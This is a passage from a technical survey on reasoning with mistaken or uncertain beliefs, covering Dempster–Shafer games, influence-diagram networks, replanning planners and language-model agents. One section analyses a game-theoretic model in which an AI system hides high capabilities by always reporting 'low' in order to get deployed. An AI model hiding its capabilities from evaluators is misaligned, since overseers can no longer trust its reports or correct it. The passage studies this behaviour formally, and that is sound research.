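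The model builds on the Bayesian coalitional games of Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham, in which all players share a prior probability distribution. Grabisch and Lorenzini instead give each player a separate mass function, and players compare contracts by the Choquet integral. If all players have the same mass function, a contract is in the core whenever, for every group, the members' lower expectations from the contract add up to at least the lower expectation of what the group could earn alone. When the mass functions differ, the survey gives only a necessary condition for a contract to be in the core.

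Without a common prior, the core can be empty, as a small example shows. Carol and Dave run a stall that earns 12 in any weather, and either would earn nothing alone. Carol has a belief of 0.8 that it will rain, and Dave has a belief of 0.7 that it will not. The rest of their mass is undecided. They could take 6 each. But if Carol gets all 12 when it rains and Dave gets all 12 when it doesn't, she values her share at 9.6 and he values his at 8.4, so together they block the equal split. The definition doesn't forbid debts, so they would both prefer a larger bet, however much they have already bet. Every contract is therefore blocked by one with a larger bet, which leaves the core empty.

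With probabilities, any disagreement about rain allows a bet that both players like. With Dempster–Shafer functions, such a bet exists only if one player's belief in rain exceeds the other's plausibility. Here Carol's belief of 0.8 exceeds Dave's plausibility of 0.3. If Carol's belief in rain were 0.6 and Dave's belief in dry weather 0.3, his plausibility for rain would be 0.7, and they would have no reason to bet. Undecided mass removes many of the speculative bets that players with different priors would otherwise make.

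These players cannot be as wrong as the deluded Bob, because the definition requires each player to leave every state at least some plausibility.

Players who choose separately, as in the pub game, need a different model. In *Games of Incomplete Information*, Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel (2022) extend Harsanyi's Bayesian games to Dempster–Shafer functions and show how to turn these games into equivalent ones without uncertainty, so that existing algorithms apply. They later checked their proofs with the proof assistant Coq (*Bel-Games*, 2023).

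### The price of weighing sets

A mass function can need a separate number for all but one of the non-empty sets of valuations, since the masses add up to 1 and the last can be calculated from the rest. With m environment variables, that is 2^(2^m) − 2 free numbers. For four variables, a mass function can need 65,534 numbers, while a probability distribution needs 15.

In practice most sets have no mass. Storing Carol's remark takes one number, and a modeller can store twenty such remarks as twenty formulas, each with a reliability. Combining them is harder, since twenty remarks can produce over a million different sets. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) cites a proof that computing the combined belief is #P-complete even if every source, like Carol, supports just one statement.

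Sampling reduces the computing time, as it does with probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief*, a 1991 paper by Nic Wilson, calls the general pessimism about computing time misguided. The algorithm draws at random which sources are informed, discards the draw if their statements contradict one another, and otherwise checks whether they imply A. The share of the remaining draws that imply A estimates Bel(A). The time grows only in proportion to the number of sources and of valuations, as long as the conflict between sources stays within bounds. Strong conflict makes the method slow because most draws are discarded. In Zadeh's example, only one draw in 10,000 is usable. Having many variables also slows it, since twenty variables have over a million valuations.

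The complexity of checking whether an outcome is stable depends on how the input describes the masses. If the input lists every set with its valuations, the check is coNP-complete, as with belief functions. If it gives the sets as formulas, the check is Π2p-complete, as for pessimists. If it gives only the separate sources, the check is at least as hard as with compactly described probabilities, because independent sources, one for each variable, can describe a uniform distribution.

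### Bayesian objections and sets of distributions

Bayesians object that an agent who acts on lower expectations can turn down a certain gain. Suppose Bob has no evidence about whether Alice likes him. One bet pays him 3 if she does and costs him 2 if she does not, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Each has a lower expectation of −2, so he refuses each on its own, although together they would give him 1 for certain. If someone offers him both at once, he accepts, because he evaluates the pair as a whole. He loses the gain only if he must answer one offer without knowing about the other. A Bayesian who assigns a probability of one half to Alice liking him would take either bet, relying on a probability for which there is no evidence.

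Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No probability distribution fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. A mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set of black and yellow fits both, because it gives a belief of 1/3 to red and 0 to black, and a belief of 2/3 to "black or yellow" and 1/3 to "red or yellow".

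This is evidence of how people choose. On how they should choose, Denœux reports that Jean-Yves Jaffray adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice to mass functions. With one further axiom, they imply that the value of a set depends only on its best and worst results. This allows the lower expectation but rules out the pignistic rule, which Smets had adopted to protect agents from series of bets that lose overall whatever happens. The pignistic rule also depends on how finely the agent describes the world. Without evidence, Bob gives "she likes me" a probability of one half, but one third once he splits the alternative into "she dislikes me" and "she is indifferent".

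Another objection is that it is unclear what the numbers mean, and defenders of the theory interpret them differently. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* derives Bel and Pl as the tightest bounds that a given state of knowledge allows on a probability, and derives Dempster's rule from independence assumptions. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* rejects any interpretation based on upper and lower probabilities.

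Anyone who does want bounds on probabilities can represent an agent's belief by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Every Dempster–Shafer function corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give each statement a probability of at least its Bel. The lower expectation is then the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. But some credal sets match no Dempster–Shafer function. Suppose Bob knows that p and q each have probability one half but knows nothing about how they are related. If Bel(p) and Bel(¬p) are both one half, the valuations in each set with mass must agree on whether p is true. The same holds for q. Each set with mass therefore contains only one valuation, so the masses fix the relation between p and q, which Bob does not know.

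The two approaches also update differently. Suppose Bob knows that the probability of ALB is one half but has no idea how likely Alice was to ask after him, either if she likes him or if she does not, and then hears that she did. By Dempster's rule, his belief and plausibility for ALB both stay at one half. If he instead updates every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule, his probability for ALB can be anything from 0 to 1 because, for all he knows, she would ask only if she liked him, or only if she did not. The credal set represents what Bob knows more faithfully, but updating it on a true announcement takes him from a precise probability to complete ignorance about ALB.

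## Mistaken models of the whole game: influence diagrams with private beliefs

Bob may be wrong about other parts of the game as well as ALB. He may misjudge what Alice wants, what she can see, or what she believes about him. A type in a Bayesian game can record such mistakes, but it combines everything a player knows and believes into one label. An influence diagram represents the game as a graph. A modeller can give each agent its own graph and compare the graphs to find where an agent is wrong.

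### Drawing a game as a graph

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams for single decision-makers, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several agents in 2001. A multi-agent influence diagram has three types of node:

- A chance node is a variable that no agent controls, such as ALB. It comes with probabilities for its values.
- A decision node is a choice that belongs to one agent.
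- A utility node gives one agent's payoff.

An arrow into a chance or utility node shows what that node depends on. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent sees the variable before choosing. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that if the link is missing, the agent chooses without knowing the variable's value. In the pub game, a link runs from ALB to Alice's decision but not to Bob's. If Alice's friend is going to tell Bob the truth, the modeller adds a link from ALB to Bob's decision.

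Such a diagram describes a single game that every player understands correctly. Its probability for ALB acts as a common prior, which cannot represent Bob's delusion, so Bob's view of the game needs a separate diagram.

An agent can also use a diagram to represent how another agent decides. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that an arrow from a variable into the other agent's decision then expresses the belief that the other agent takes that variable into account. A false belief about what the other agent knows can therefore appear as a missing or extra arrow.

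### Diagrams that refer to other diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) connects several influence diagrams into a network. Each diagram, called a block, is one mental model of the game. Blocks contain an extra kind of chance node, the Mod node, which expresses one agent's belief about how a particular decision is made and whose possible values are the blocks of the network. If Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision assigns 0.8 to a block, Bob thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice uses that block to decide. A block may also replace a decision with a fixed rule, to represent someone who does not reason about the game.

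In their baseball example, a different Alice manages the batting team and a different Bob the pitching team. Alice can tell a runner to steal, that is, to run for the next base during the pitch. Bob can call a pitch-out, a deliberately wide pitch that makes it easier to throw the runner out. The runner's speed is an environment variable. A pitch-out raises the chance of throwing the runner out from 0.6 to 0.8 if he is slow, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if he is fast.

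Suppose Alice's team is leading. A successful steal is worth 110 to her. If the other team throws the runner out, she gets −60 after a pitch-out and −80 otherwise. If she holds the runner, she gets 10 when Bob has wasted a pitch-out and 0 otherwise. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers. This gives the following averages for Alice.

| Alice's choice | Bob pitches out | Bob pitches normally |
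|---|---|---|
| Steal with a slow runner | −26 | −4 |
| Steal with a fast runner | 42 | 72 |
| Hold the runner | 10 | 0 |

Alice should steal if the runner is fast and hold him if he is slow, whatever Bob does. Bob correctly believes that the runner is slow, but he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice believes the runner is fast and assumes Bob believes it too. The network has a main block with a slow runner and a second block with a fast one. In Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision, the main block has probability 0.2 and the second has probability 0.8.

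Bob expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 from a pitch-out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from a normal pitch, so he pitches out. (Gal and Pfeffer report that he does not, but their payoffs favor a pitch-out whenever he gives a steal a probability above 5/16.) In the main block, which represents reality here, Alice knows that the runner is slow and holds him. Bob therefore wastes a pitch and loses 10, although he was right about the environment variable and mistaken only about Alice's belief.

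Two blocks can also refer to each other, which represents an endless chain of "I think that you think" without writing out every level. Because Mod nodes are ordinary chance nodes, they can depend on other variables. In a vote, for instance, Alice can suspect that two rivals are following the same secret agreement, which makes her predictions about them correlated.

### The best strategy and the one actually played

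A modeller can give Alice a false belief about the runner by setting her own Mod node to the block in which he is fast. She then tells him to steal, expecting an average utility of 42 but getting −26. Her best strategy in the main block is still to hold him.

Gal and Pfeffer therefore define two strategies for each decision. The best-response strategy maximises the agent's expected payoff, given the beliefs in the block. The actually played strategy describes what the agent does, and it can mix in behaviour from other blocks. Suppose experts are calling for a pitch-out and Bob has a 0.3 chance of giving in to them. If he would otherwise pitch out with probability x, he does so with probability 0.3 + 0.7x. In equilibrium, agents respond to what others actually play, which may differ from those others' best-response strategies.

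An agent can even plan around its own future mistakes. In another of their examples, a toothpaste company decides first whether to advertise and then whether to raise production. Advertising increases the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7. But the executives know that once they have paid for an advertisement, they will believe the probability is 0.9. The table gives expected profits.

| | Keep production | Raise production |
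|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 15 | 10 |
| Advertisement, true probability (0.7) | 23 | 7 |
| Advertisement, as the executives will see it (0.9) | 41 | 49 |

After advertising, the best strategy is to keep production as it is, but the executives will raise it and earn 7. They therefore do better not to advertise, which earns them 15. Without the bias, they would advertise and earn 23. (The table doubles one loss, from 70 to 140. With the published figure, raising production after an advertisement is right even at 0.7, so the bias does no harm and the company should advertise.)

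### Size compared with Bayesian games

Gal and Pfeffer prove that every Bayesian game has an equivalent network that grows only linearly with the size of the game. Each type becomes a block, and its beliefs about the other players' types become the probabilities of Mod nodes.

Converting in the other direction can make the description exponentially larger. The network is first converted into a single influence diagram, which adds little because the diagram needs at most one copy of each block per agent. The growth comes from turning that diagram into a game tree and then into a table of complete strategies. An agent that sees ten true-or-false variables before choosing between two actions can be in 1,024 situations, so it has 2^1024 complete strategies, a number with 309 digits. Gal and Pfeffer call this method brute-force and leave open whether a more compact one exists.

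A network can also use structure in the payoffs to represent them with fewer entries. With ten players who have two types and two actions each, a full payoff table for one player has 1,048,576 entries. If the payoff is a sum of nine terms, each involving only that player and one other, 144 entries are enough. This is an advantage over Bayesian games written out in full, but not over compact formats such as action graphs.

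They also complain that types in Bayesian games are obscure. If two types of Alice have different expected payoffs from stealing, the game does not show whether they disagree about the runner's speed or want different things. With belief functions, an observer could not tell a mistaken player from one with a different goal, and in a Bayesian game even the analyst's model may fail to distinguish them. In a network, a mistaken belief about the runner's speed appears as a different probability in one block's speed node.

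### Guessing what the opponent guesses

Gal and Pfeffer tested their approach on repeated rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent, who may be doing the same. In a programming competition in 2000, players who chose at random finished in the middle. The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, accounted for several levels of this reasoning. According to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the program derived six strategies from every prediction.

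In the network, Bob models Alice. Both have access to a predictor that estimates Alice's next move from past moves. Suppose it predicts rock.

| Player | Reasoning | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Follows the predictor | rock |
| Bob | Expects Alice to follow the predictor | paper |
| Alice | Expects Bob to play paper | scissors |
| Bob | Expects Alice to play scissors | rock |
| Alice | Expects Bob to play rock | paper |

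Two more steps would bring Alice back to rock, so three models of her cover every level. Bob's program assigns each model a probability of being the one she is using. After every round, it updates these probabilities and its estimate of the predictor, and then plays the best response.

The program played 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the top ten contestants and won every match. It used only the last four rounds of history, while the contestants could use 100. It did best against programs that made definite predictions from patterns and did not account for the possibility that an opponent might be modelling them. It also beat programs designed to second-guess their opponents.

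This shows that explicit models of an opponent's reasoning can work in practice, but Gal and Pfeffer had switched off Iocaine Powder's return to random play when it was losing, a defence that would have limited its losses and hidden its reasoning. They also did not test their program without the higher levels, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of modelling Alice's reasoning from that of learning quickly. In addition, no contestant was designed to beat the new program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which tests strategies written by language models against a similar population of programs, notes that an agent can beat most of a population and still be very vulnerable to one opponent.

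### An honesty test mistaken for a capability test

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives each agent beliefs about complete models of the game. A subjective model consists of an influence diagram and, for each agent in it, a probability distribution over subjective models. One of these models, the objective model, describes the actual game and the agents' actual beliefs. Since every model includes the agents' beliefs about models, a short list of models can represent beliefs about beliefs at every level.

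A coherence condition requires each agent to give positive probability only to models in which it has the beliefs it actually has. So agents always know their own beliefs, but they may be certain of a false model.

In the main example, a human tests an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The system knows its capability level and reports either "high" or "low". The human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing for honesty, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities.

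| | Actual game, as the human sees it | The AI system's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capabilities and report | Report only |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if they are high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI system's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In one equilibrium of the actual game, the AI system reports truthfully and the human deploys only after a true report. In one equilibrium of the AI system's model, the system always reports "low" and the human deploys only after "low". The report then carries no information, so the human expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying, which is better than 0.

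If both act on their own models, the AI system always reports "low" and the human deploys it only after a true report. A system with high capabilities tries to hide them, but the human can see them and refuses to deploy it. The system expects a payoff of 1 but receives 0.8 on average.

This behaviour is not an equilibrium in either model, so an analyst who looked for equilibria in either diagram alone would not predict it. In the actual game, the AI system could raise its average to 1 by telling the truth. In the AI system's own model, the human cannot see its capabilities and so cannot make deployment depend on whether the report is true.

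Two subjective models represent the whole situation. In the first, which is the objective model, the human is certain of the first model and the AI system is certain of the second. In the second, both are certain of the second model. The example of the deluded Bob has the same structure. Alice is certain of a model in which she does not like Bob, and Bob is certain of a model in which she likes him and they both know it.

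### Do the older networks need a common prior?

A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) × p(S)

for every agent i and model S′, where P_i^S(S′) is the probability that i gives to S′ when S is the objective model. The AI system gives zero probability to the actual game in both models, so the sum for the actual game is zero. A common prior would therefore imply that the actual situation could never arise.

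In their 2008 article, Gal and Pfeffer call it natural to relax the common-prior assumption once each mental model has its own block, and their conclusion lists agents without a common prior among the cases that their networks can express. This contradicts the claim by Foxabbott and colleagues that the 2008 networks assume a common prior, an assumption they say their own diagrams drop.

Their baseball example confirms this. Bob thinks the runner is slow and gives probability 0.8 to an Alice who is certain that Bob thinks the runner is fast. If Bob's state of mind can arise, a common prior must give positive probability to his meeting this Alice, because he considers it likely. But it must also give that meeting probability zero, because this Alice rules it out. The theorem about Bayesian games also supports this, since Gal and Pfeffer define those games with a separate distribution for each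 type and don't require the distributions to come from one prior. The mistaken description may have arisen because Bayesian games usually include a common prior.

The two formalisms differ in how they treat a mistaken agent. A network would represent the two tests as two blocks, with the AI system's own Mod node set to the capability test. The system's report would then count as a departure from its best strategy in the main block. In the 2025 diagrams, the same report is the best choice given the system's beliefs.

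### When equilibrium rules out too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games have a Nash equilibrium if everything is finite and agents never forget what they have seen or done, but they do not trust that equilibrium to predict what agents will do. A strategy has to specify what an agent would do in every subjective model, including those the agent considers impossible. The human is certain that the capability test is not taking place, so what the human would do in that test does not affect the human's expected payoff. The human can therefore act at random there in equilibrium.

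The AI system, however, is certain that the capability test is taking place and that the human knows this. It should therefore expect the human to respond sensibly, but in equilibrium it may have to expect the human to act randomly.

The problem extends beyond their example. If the human's strategy is never to deploy in the capability test, the AI system expects −1 whatever it reports, so any way of reporting is a best response, even always reporting the opposite of the truth. The human can still use the sensible strategy in the honesty test, so every way of reporting is part of some Nash equilibrium.

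Bayesian equilibrium instead requires each agent to respond as well as it can in every model, given its beliefs there. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in a version of their framework based on game trees. They do not extend it to diagrams, because it applies at a stage before the agents' beliefs are settled, and their diagrams do not represent that stage.

Their alternative, recursive best response, cuts off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth. At the bottom, an agent takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed and solves an ordinary decision problem. The solution becomes the fixed behaviour one level up, and so on until the actual game. For the AI example, they use three steps:

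1. The AI system thinks that the human expects truthful reports. In its model, the human therefore deploys only after "low".
2. The AI system's best response is always to report "low".
3. The human foresees this, sees the actual capabilities, and deploys only if the report is true.

This produces the behaviour that did not occur in equilibrium in either diagram, and each agent expects the others to act sensibly on their beliefs. But the answer depends on the assumption made at the bottom level of reasoning, as the next table shows.

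| What the AI system thinks the human expects | When it thinks the human will deploy | What it reports | When the human actually deploys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | After "low" | "Low" | If its capabilities are low |
| Reversed reports | After "high" | "High" | If its capabilities are high |
| Random reports | Always | Either, since it is indifferent | If the report happens to be true |

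Foxabbott and colleagues justify truthful reports as a plausible default expectation. That is reasonable here, but in other games the modeller may have no obvious default. The number of decision problems can also grow exponentially with depth. If each agent considers m models of the other at every level, a hierarchy of depth k can have m^k decision problems at the bottom.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

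An agent with a finite chain of beliefs is also open to manipulation by an opponent that reasons one level deeper. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent cannot correctly infer such an opponent's intentions, because its own model contains only shallower reasoners. But the agent may still notice that the opponent's behaviour does not fit the model.

They add a mechanism that compares what an opponent does with what the agent's model predicts. If the two differ too much, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. One of their tests is a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The threat of refusal deters the player who reasons more deeply, and the mechanism led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation. They also warn that if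 the mechanism is too sensitive, it will detect deception where there is none.

An AI system with high capabilities could use such a mechanism in the honesty test. In its model, the human always deploys after "low", so if the human refuses, the system can infer that something in the model is wrong, even if it cannot tell what.

The mechanism does not help if a wrong model makes correct predictions. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents that are unsure which variables cause which, and defines a steady state as one in which an agent's beliefs can explain the feedback from the action those beliefs recommend. An AI system with low capabilities is in such a state. It reports "low" and the human deploys it, as its model predicts, so it could take the honesty test any number of times and still believe that it was a capability test.

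## Planners and language-model agents that act on simplified beliefs

Many agents, unlike the AI system in the honesty test, soon find out when they have assumed something false, so a very crude belief may be enough for them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that lead to a goal.

### FF-Replan

In 2004, the International Planning Competition held its first contest for problems in which actions have uncertain results. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the contest. Ten planners from seven groups took part. Each was given 20 problems, with 15 minutes for 30 attempts at each problem. After every action, a server sent the planner the current state of the world, so the only uncertainty was about what its next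 actions would do.

Most entrants reasoned with probabilities throughout. The winner, FF-Replan, used them only to find the most likely result of each action, and ignored all other results. It then used FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, to find a sequence of actions that reached the goal. FF-Replan followed this plan until something unexpected happened, then made a new plan from its current state (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007).

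FF-Replan's assumptions about its actions resemble a belief function β_i, except that the planner never revises them. It updates only its record of the current state. Even after a block has slipped five times, the planner still assumes that the block won't slip on the next attempt.

A later version treats each possible result of an action as a separate action that the planner may choose. It plans as an optimistic agent with a set of valuations would. Yoon and colleagues ran it on the 2004 problems after the competition. The table shows how many attempts reached the goal, with the runner-up, mGPT, for comparison.

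| 2004 problems | What can go wrong | FF-Replan, most likely result | FF-Replan, any possible result | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld and Boxworld (14 problems) | A block slips, or a truck ends up in the wrong city | 360 of 420 | 420 of 420 | 150 of 420 |
| Fileworld | The right folder for a file is random | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Zeno Travel | Boarding and other steps usually take many tries | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
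| Tireworld with a breakdown service | A flat tyre is expensive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tireworld without one | A flat tyre with no spare ends the attempt | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | A dropped disk is lost for good | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | A block may destroy what it stands on | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Younes and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's victory mainly to the large share of problems that were ordinary planning problems with a little noise added. They note that most other planners did better on the rest.

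Some of the low scores are almost exactly what a planner that ignores risk would be expected to get. The shortest route in Tireworld has nine steps, each with a 15 per cent chance of a flat tyre, so a driver who takes it without collecting spares arrives with probability 0.85^9, or about 0.23, which is about 7 times in 30 attempts. Younes and colleagues calculate that the best strategy, which makes detours for spare tyres, succeeds with probability 0.57. In Towers of Hanoise, moving two disks at a time takes the fewest moves but is riskier until the largest disk is in place. A planner that always moves two disks succeeds with probability 0.37, or about 11 times in 30, compared with 0.62 for the best strategy.

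A planner's success rate can also overstate how well it performs. In the version of Tireworld with a breakdown service, FF-Replan always reached its destination, but one call to the service cost as much as arriving was worth. Younes and colleagues give an average score of −29 for driving straight there and paying for repairs. Staying at home earns 0, and the best strategy earns just under 45.

The first version of FF-Replan was too pessimistic in Zeno Travel. An attempt to board a passenger succeeds with probability 1/20, so the most likely result is that nothing happens. The planner therefore treated boarding as impossible and found no plan, although it only had to keep trying. Agent 1 made a similar mistake in the (r, s) game when it gave up a goal it could have achieved.

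FF-Replan did not enter the next competition, in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on the competition's nine domains. Averaged over the domains, the second version reached the goal in 77 per cent of attempts, the first in 41 per cent, and the official winner, FPG, in 54 per cent. The second version ranked first in five domains and second in the other four. Yoon and colleagues caution that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Exploding Blocksworld was much easier in 2006 than in 2004, and their planner's result in Tireworld seems to have been due to luck with the tyres.

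These contests don't isolate the effect of the belief, because the rival planners also searched in different ways. FF-Replan may have won because FF was fast, although it could use FF only because it had simplified the problem. Comparing its two versions isolates the effect better, since both use FF. That comparison suggests that considering a set of possible results works better than assuming a single one, at least for a planner that expects to get the result it wants and can try again if it doesn't.

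### When a false assumption is cheap

In Blocksworld, each block that the planner puts down slips with probability 0.25 and lands on the table. The planner detects this at once and can pick the block up again, so it needs four tries for every three blocks on average. A planner that accounted for the odds of slipping would mostly choose the same actions. The false assumption that blocks never slip therefore does little harm beyond the time spent replanning.

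In Exploding Blocksworld, a block that has not yet detonated has a 30 per cent chance of doing so each time the planner puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The usual first step is to unstack everything onto the table, which with seven blocks has a 92 per cent chance of destroying the table. The planner again sees its error at once, but it can't restore the table. A careful planner first sets blocks off on top of others it does not need, which raises its chance of success in the competition problem to 49 per cent.

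A state from which the goal is out of reach is a dead end. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when a planner loses by ignoring probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their three conditions:

1. More than one path leads to the goal.
2. Where the paths divide, the planner's choice affects which one it is likely to follow.
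3. There is a dead end that the planner can avoid by choosing well. At some point, two actions both leave a chance of success, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end.

The third condition excludes ordinary Blocksworld, which has no dead ends, as well as problems in which every choice is equally dangerous.

In their simplest example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If they call for help, a passer-by will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40 per cent chance of breaking their neck. The most likely result of climbing is a safe descent, and climbing takes fewer steps than calling, so the first version of FF-Replan climbs. The second also climbs, because it assumes it can choose the safe descent.

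A third simplification gives each result a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Climbing safely then has a cost of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and calling has a cost of 0, so the planner calls. These costs add up along a plan much as ranks do for independent events, and they share a weakness with ranks. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills the agent, while another has three equally likely results that all reach the goal. The planner compares 1/2 with 1/3 and chooses the first action, even though the second is certain to succeed.

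Yoon and colleagues proposed two remedies that restore the probabilities. In hindsight optimisation, the planner repeatedly draws a random future that fixes how every action will turn out and finds a plan for it. It then takes the action that most often came first in those plans. This method would still fail on the roof, because in 60 per cent of futures climbing is safe and therefore the shortest plan. Policy rollout tries each first action in many simulations, uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and compares the average time taken to reach the goal. A simulation that ends in a fall never reaches the goal, so falls count heavily against climbing. A prototype of policy rollout did significantly better than FF-Replan on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, though it has to plan many times for every move.

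Others have designed planners that look for and avoid dead ends, or have combined several planners. But Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) still describe planners that assume away uncertainty and replan at each step as strong baselines.

By these standards, Bob's belief about Alice is a bad one to simplify. He may not find out at the pub that she does not like him, and if he does, he will already have spent money on drinks.

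### Agent-BRACE

The competition planners were given the whole state of the world, but a language model playing a text adventure gets only a description of its current room and has to remember or guess the rest. The usual solutions are to give the model the full history of the game, which keeps growing, or a running summary, which may not distinguish what the model observed from what it guessed.

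*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. After each observation, the belief model rewrites a list of claims about the game, such as where an exit leads or what the player is carrying. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model then uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose an action, without access to the rest of the history. The belief model is not allowed to write down any plans.

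The labels most resemble the weights in possibilistic logic, which are also attached to formulas and matter mainly for their order. A claim can be any sentence, such as "the key is in the kitchen or the hall". But no rule determines how labelled claims combine or keeps them consistent. The instructions for updating are closer to a belief function. If an observation contradicts a claim, the belief model has to replace that claim immediately.

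Singh and colleagues rank "unknown" below "doubtful" on this scale, although their instructions define "unknown" as having no evidence and "doubtful" as having evidence against the claim. On a scale from disbelief to belief, "unknown" belongs in the middle.

They trained both models by reinforcement learning and rewarded the policy model for winning. The belief model's reward also depended on whether it took in new observations and whether its claims and labels matched the true state of the game, both judged by a larger language model, and on how evenly it used the seven labels. All the training games were of one type, Quest, in which the player has to collect an object from a house with locked doors. The test added a treasure hunt in a maze and a cooking task. The table gives the percentage of test games won, averaged over the three types, for agents built on Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion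 parameters.

| Agent | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Trained, acts on the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| The same, but writes out its reasoning first | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| MEM1, which keeps a compressed memory | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| PABU, which tracks progress and keeps selected observations | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| – with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
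| – without the rewards for accurate beliefs | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| – with a frozen belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| – with a frozen belief model that writes plain summaries | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Agent-BRACE beat the next best agent by 13 points with the smaller model and 5 with the larger. But in the cooking task, the larger model won more games when trained on the full history (75.5 per cent) or not trained at all (69.5 per cent) than with Agent-BRACE (69 per cent). In ALFWorld, a separate set of household tasks, Agent-BRACE led by 30.7 to 27.9 per cent.

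The version with two labels is the best test of whether degrees of belief help, because it changes little besides the labels. Its agent can only call a claim confirmed or unknown, which is something like a partial assignment. Going from two labels to seven added 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The smaller model gained almost all of this in the treasure hunt, with 2.5 points or less in the other two games. The gains are hard to separate from the effects of training. When Singh and colleagues kept the labels and dropped only the two rewards that depend on the judge, the larger model's score in the cooking task rose 13 points, from 69 to 82 per cent.

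The plain summaries did worst, but comparing them with the full system exaggerates the value of labels because the model that wrote the summaries was frozen. Between the two frozen versions, labelled claims scored about 12 points higher than summaries with the smaller model and 11 points higher with the larger. This is a clear advantage for separate, labelled claims, but the comparison does not distinguish the effect of the labels from the effect of listing the facts separately.

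Labelled claims also keep the policy model's input at a nearly constant length, while the full history eventually exceeds the model's context window. However, a second model has to write out the entire belief before every action.

Singh and colleagues describe the labels as increasingly well calibrated. They converted each label to a probability, such as 0.75 for "probable", and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. It was worse throughout than the 0.25 an agent would get by giving every claim a probability of one half, although Singh and colleagues write that it stayed below this level, which they call random guessing.

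Part of this poor score comes from converting "unknown" to a probability of 0, which treats having no opinion as certainty that the claim is false. Early in the games, the judge found 68 per cent of the claims labelled "unknown" to be true. Each of these true claims adds a penalty of 1, whereas a probability of one half would have added 0.25. The "confirmed" labels were more reliable, since at least 95 per cent of those claims were true. However, the model used as the judge had also rewarded the belief model during training, so the belief model may partly have learnt what the judge accepts.

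The agent does not need calibrated labels to play well. Because both models train together, the policy model can learn what "possible" means in practice, even if 84 per cent of the claims with that label are true. It might also learn to ignore the labels. Changing one claim's label mid-game and checking whether the next action changes would test this more directly than training a new agent with fewer labels.

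### A hidden royal piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asked language models for their beliefs and their moves at the same time. The models played a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to any other piece, first on the fourth turn and again after 15 more moves. The piece with royal status is called the Regent, and capturing it wins the game. The software logs every transfer, so Joshi could later check whether each belief was true.

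On every turn, the model gave a move and a short list of squares, each with a probability that the opponent's Regent was there. It could assign the remainder to "some other piece". This answer is a Dempster–Shafer function, with mass on single squares and the rest on a set. A square missing from the list has zero belief, but its plausibility can be as high as the whole remainder.

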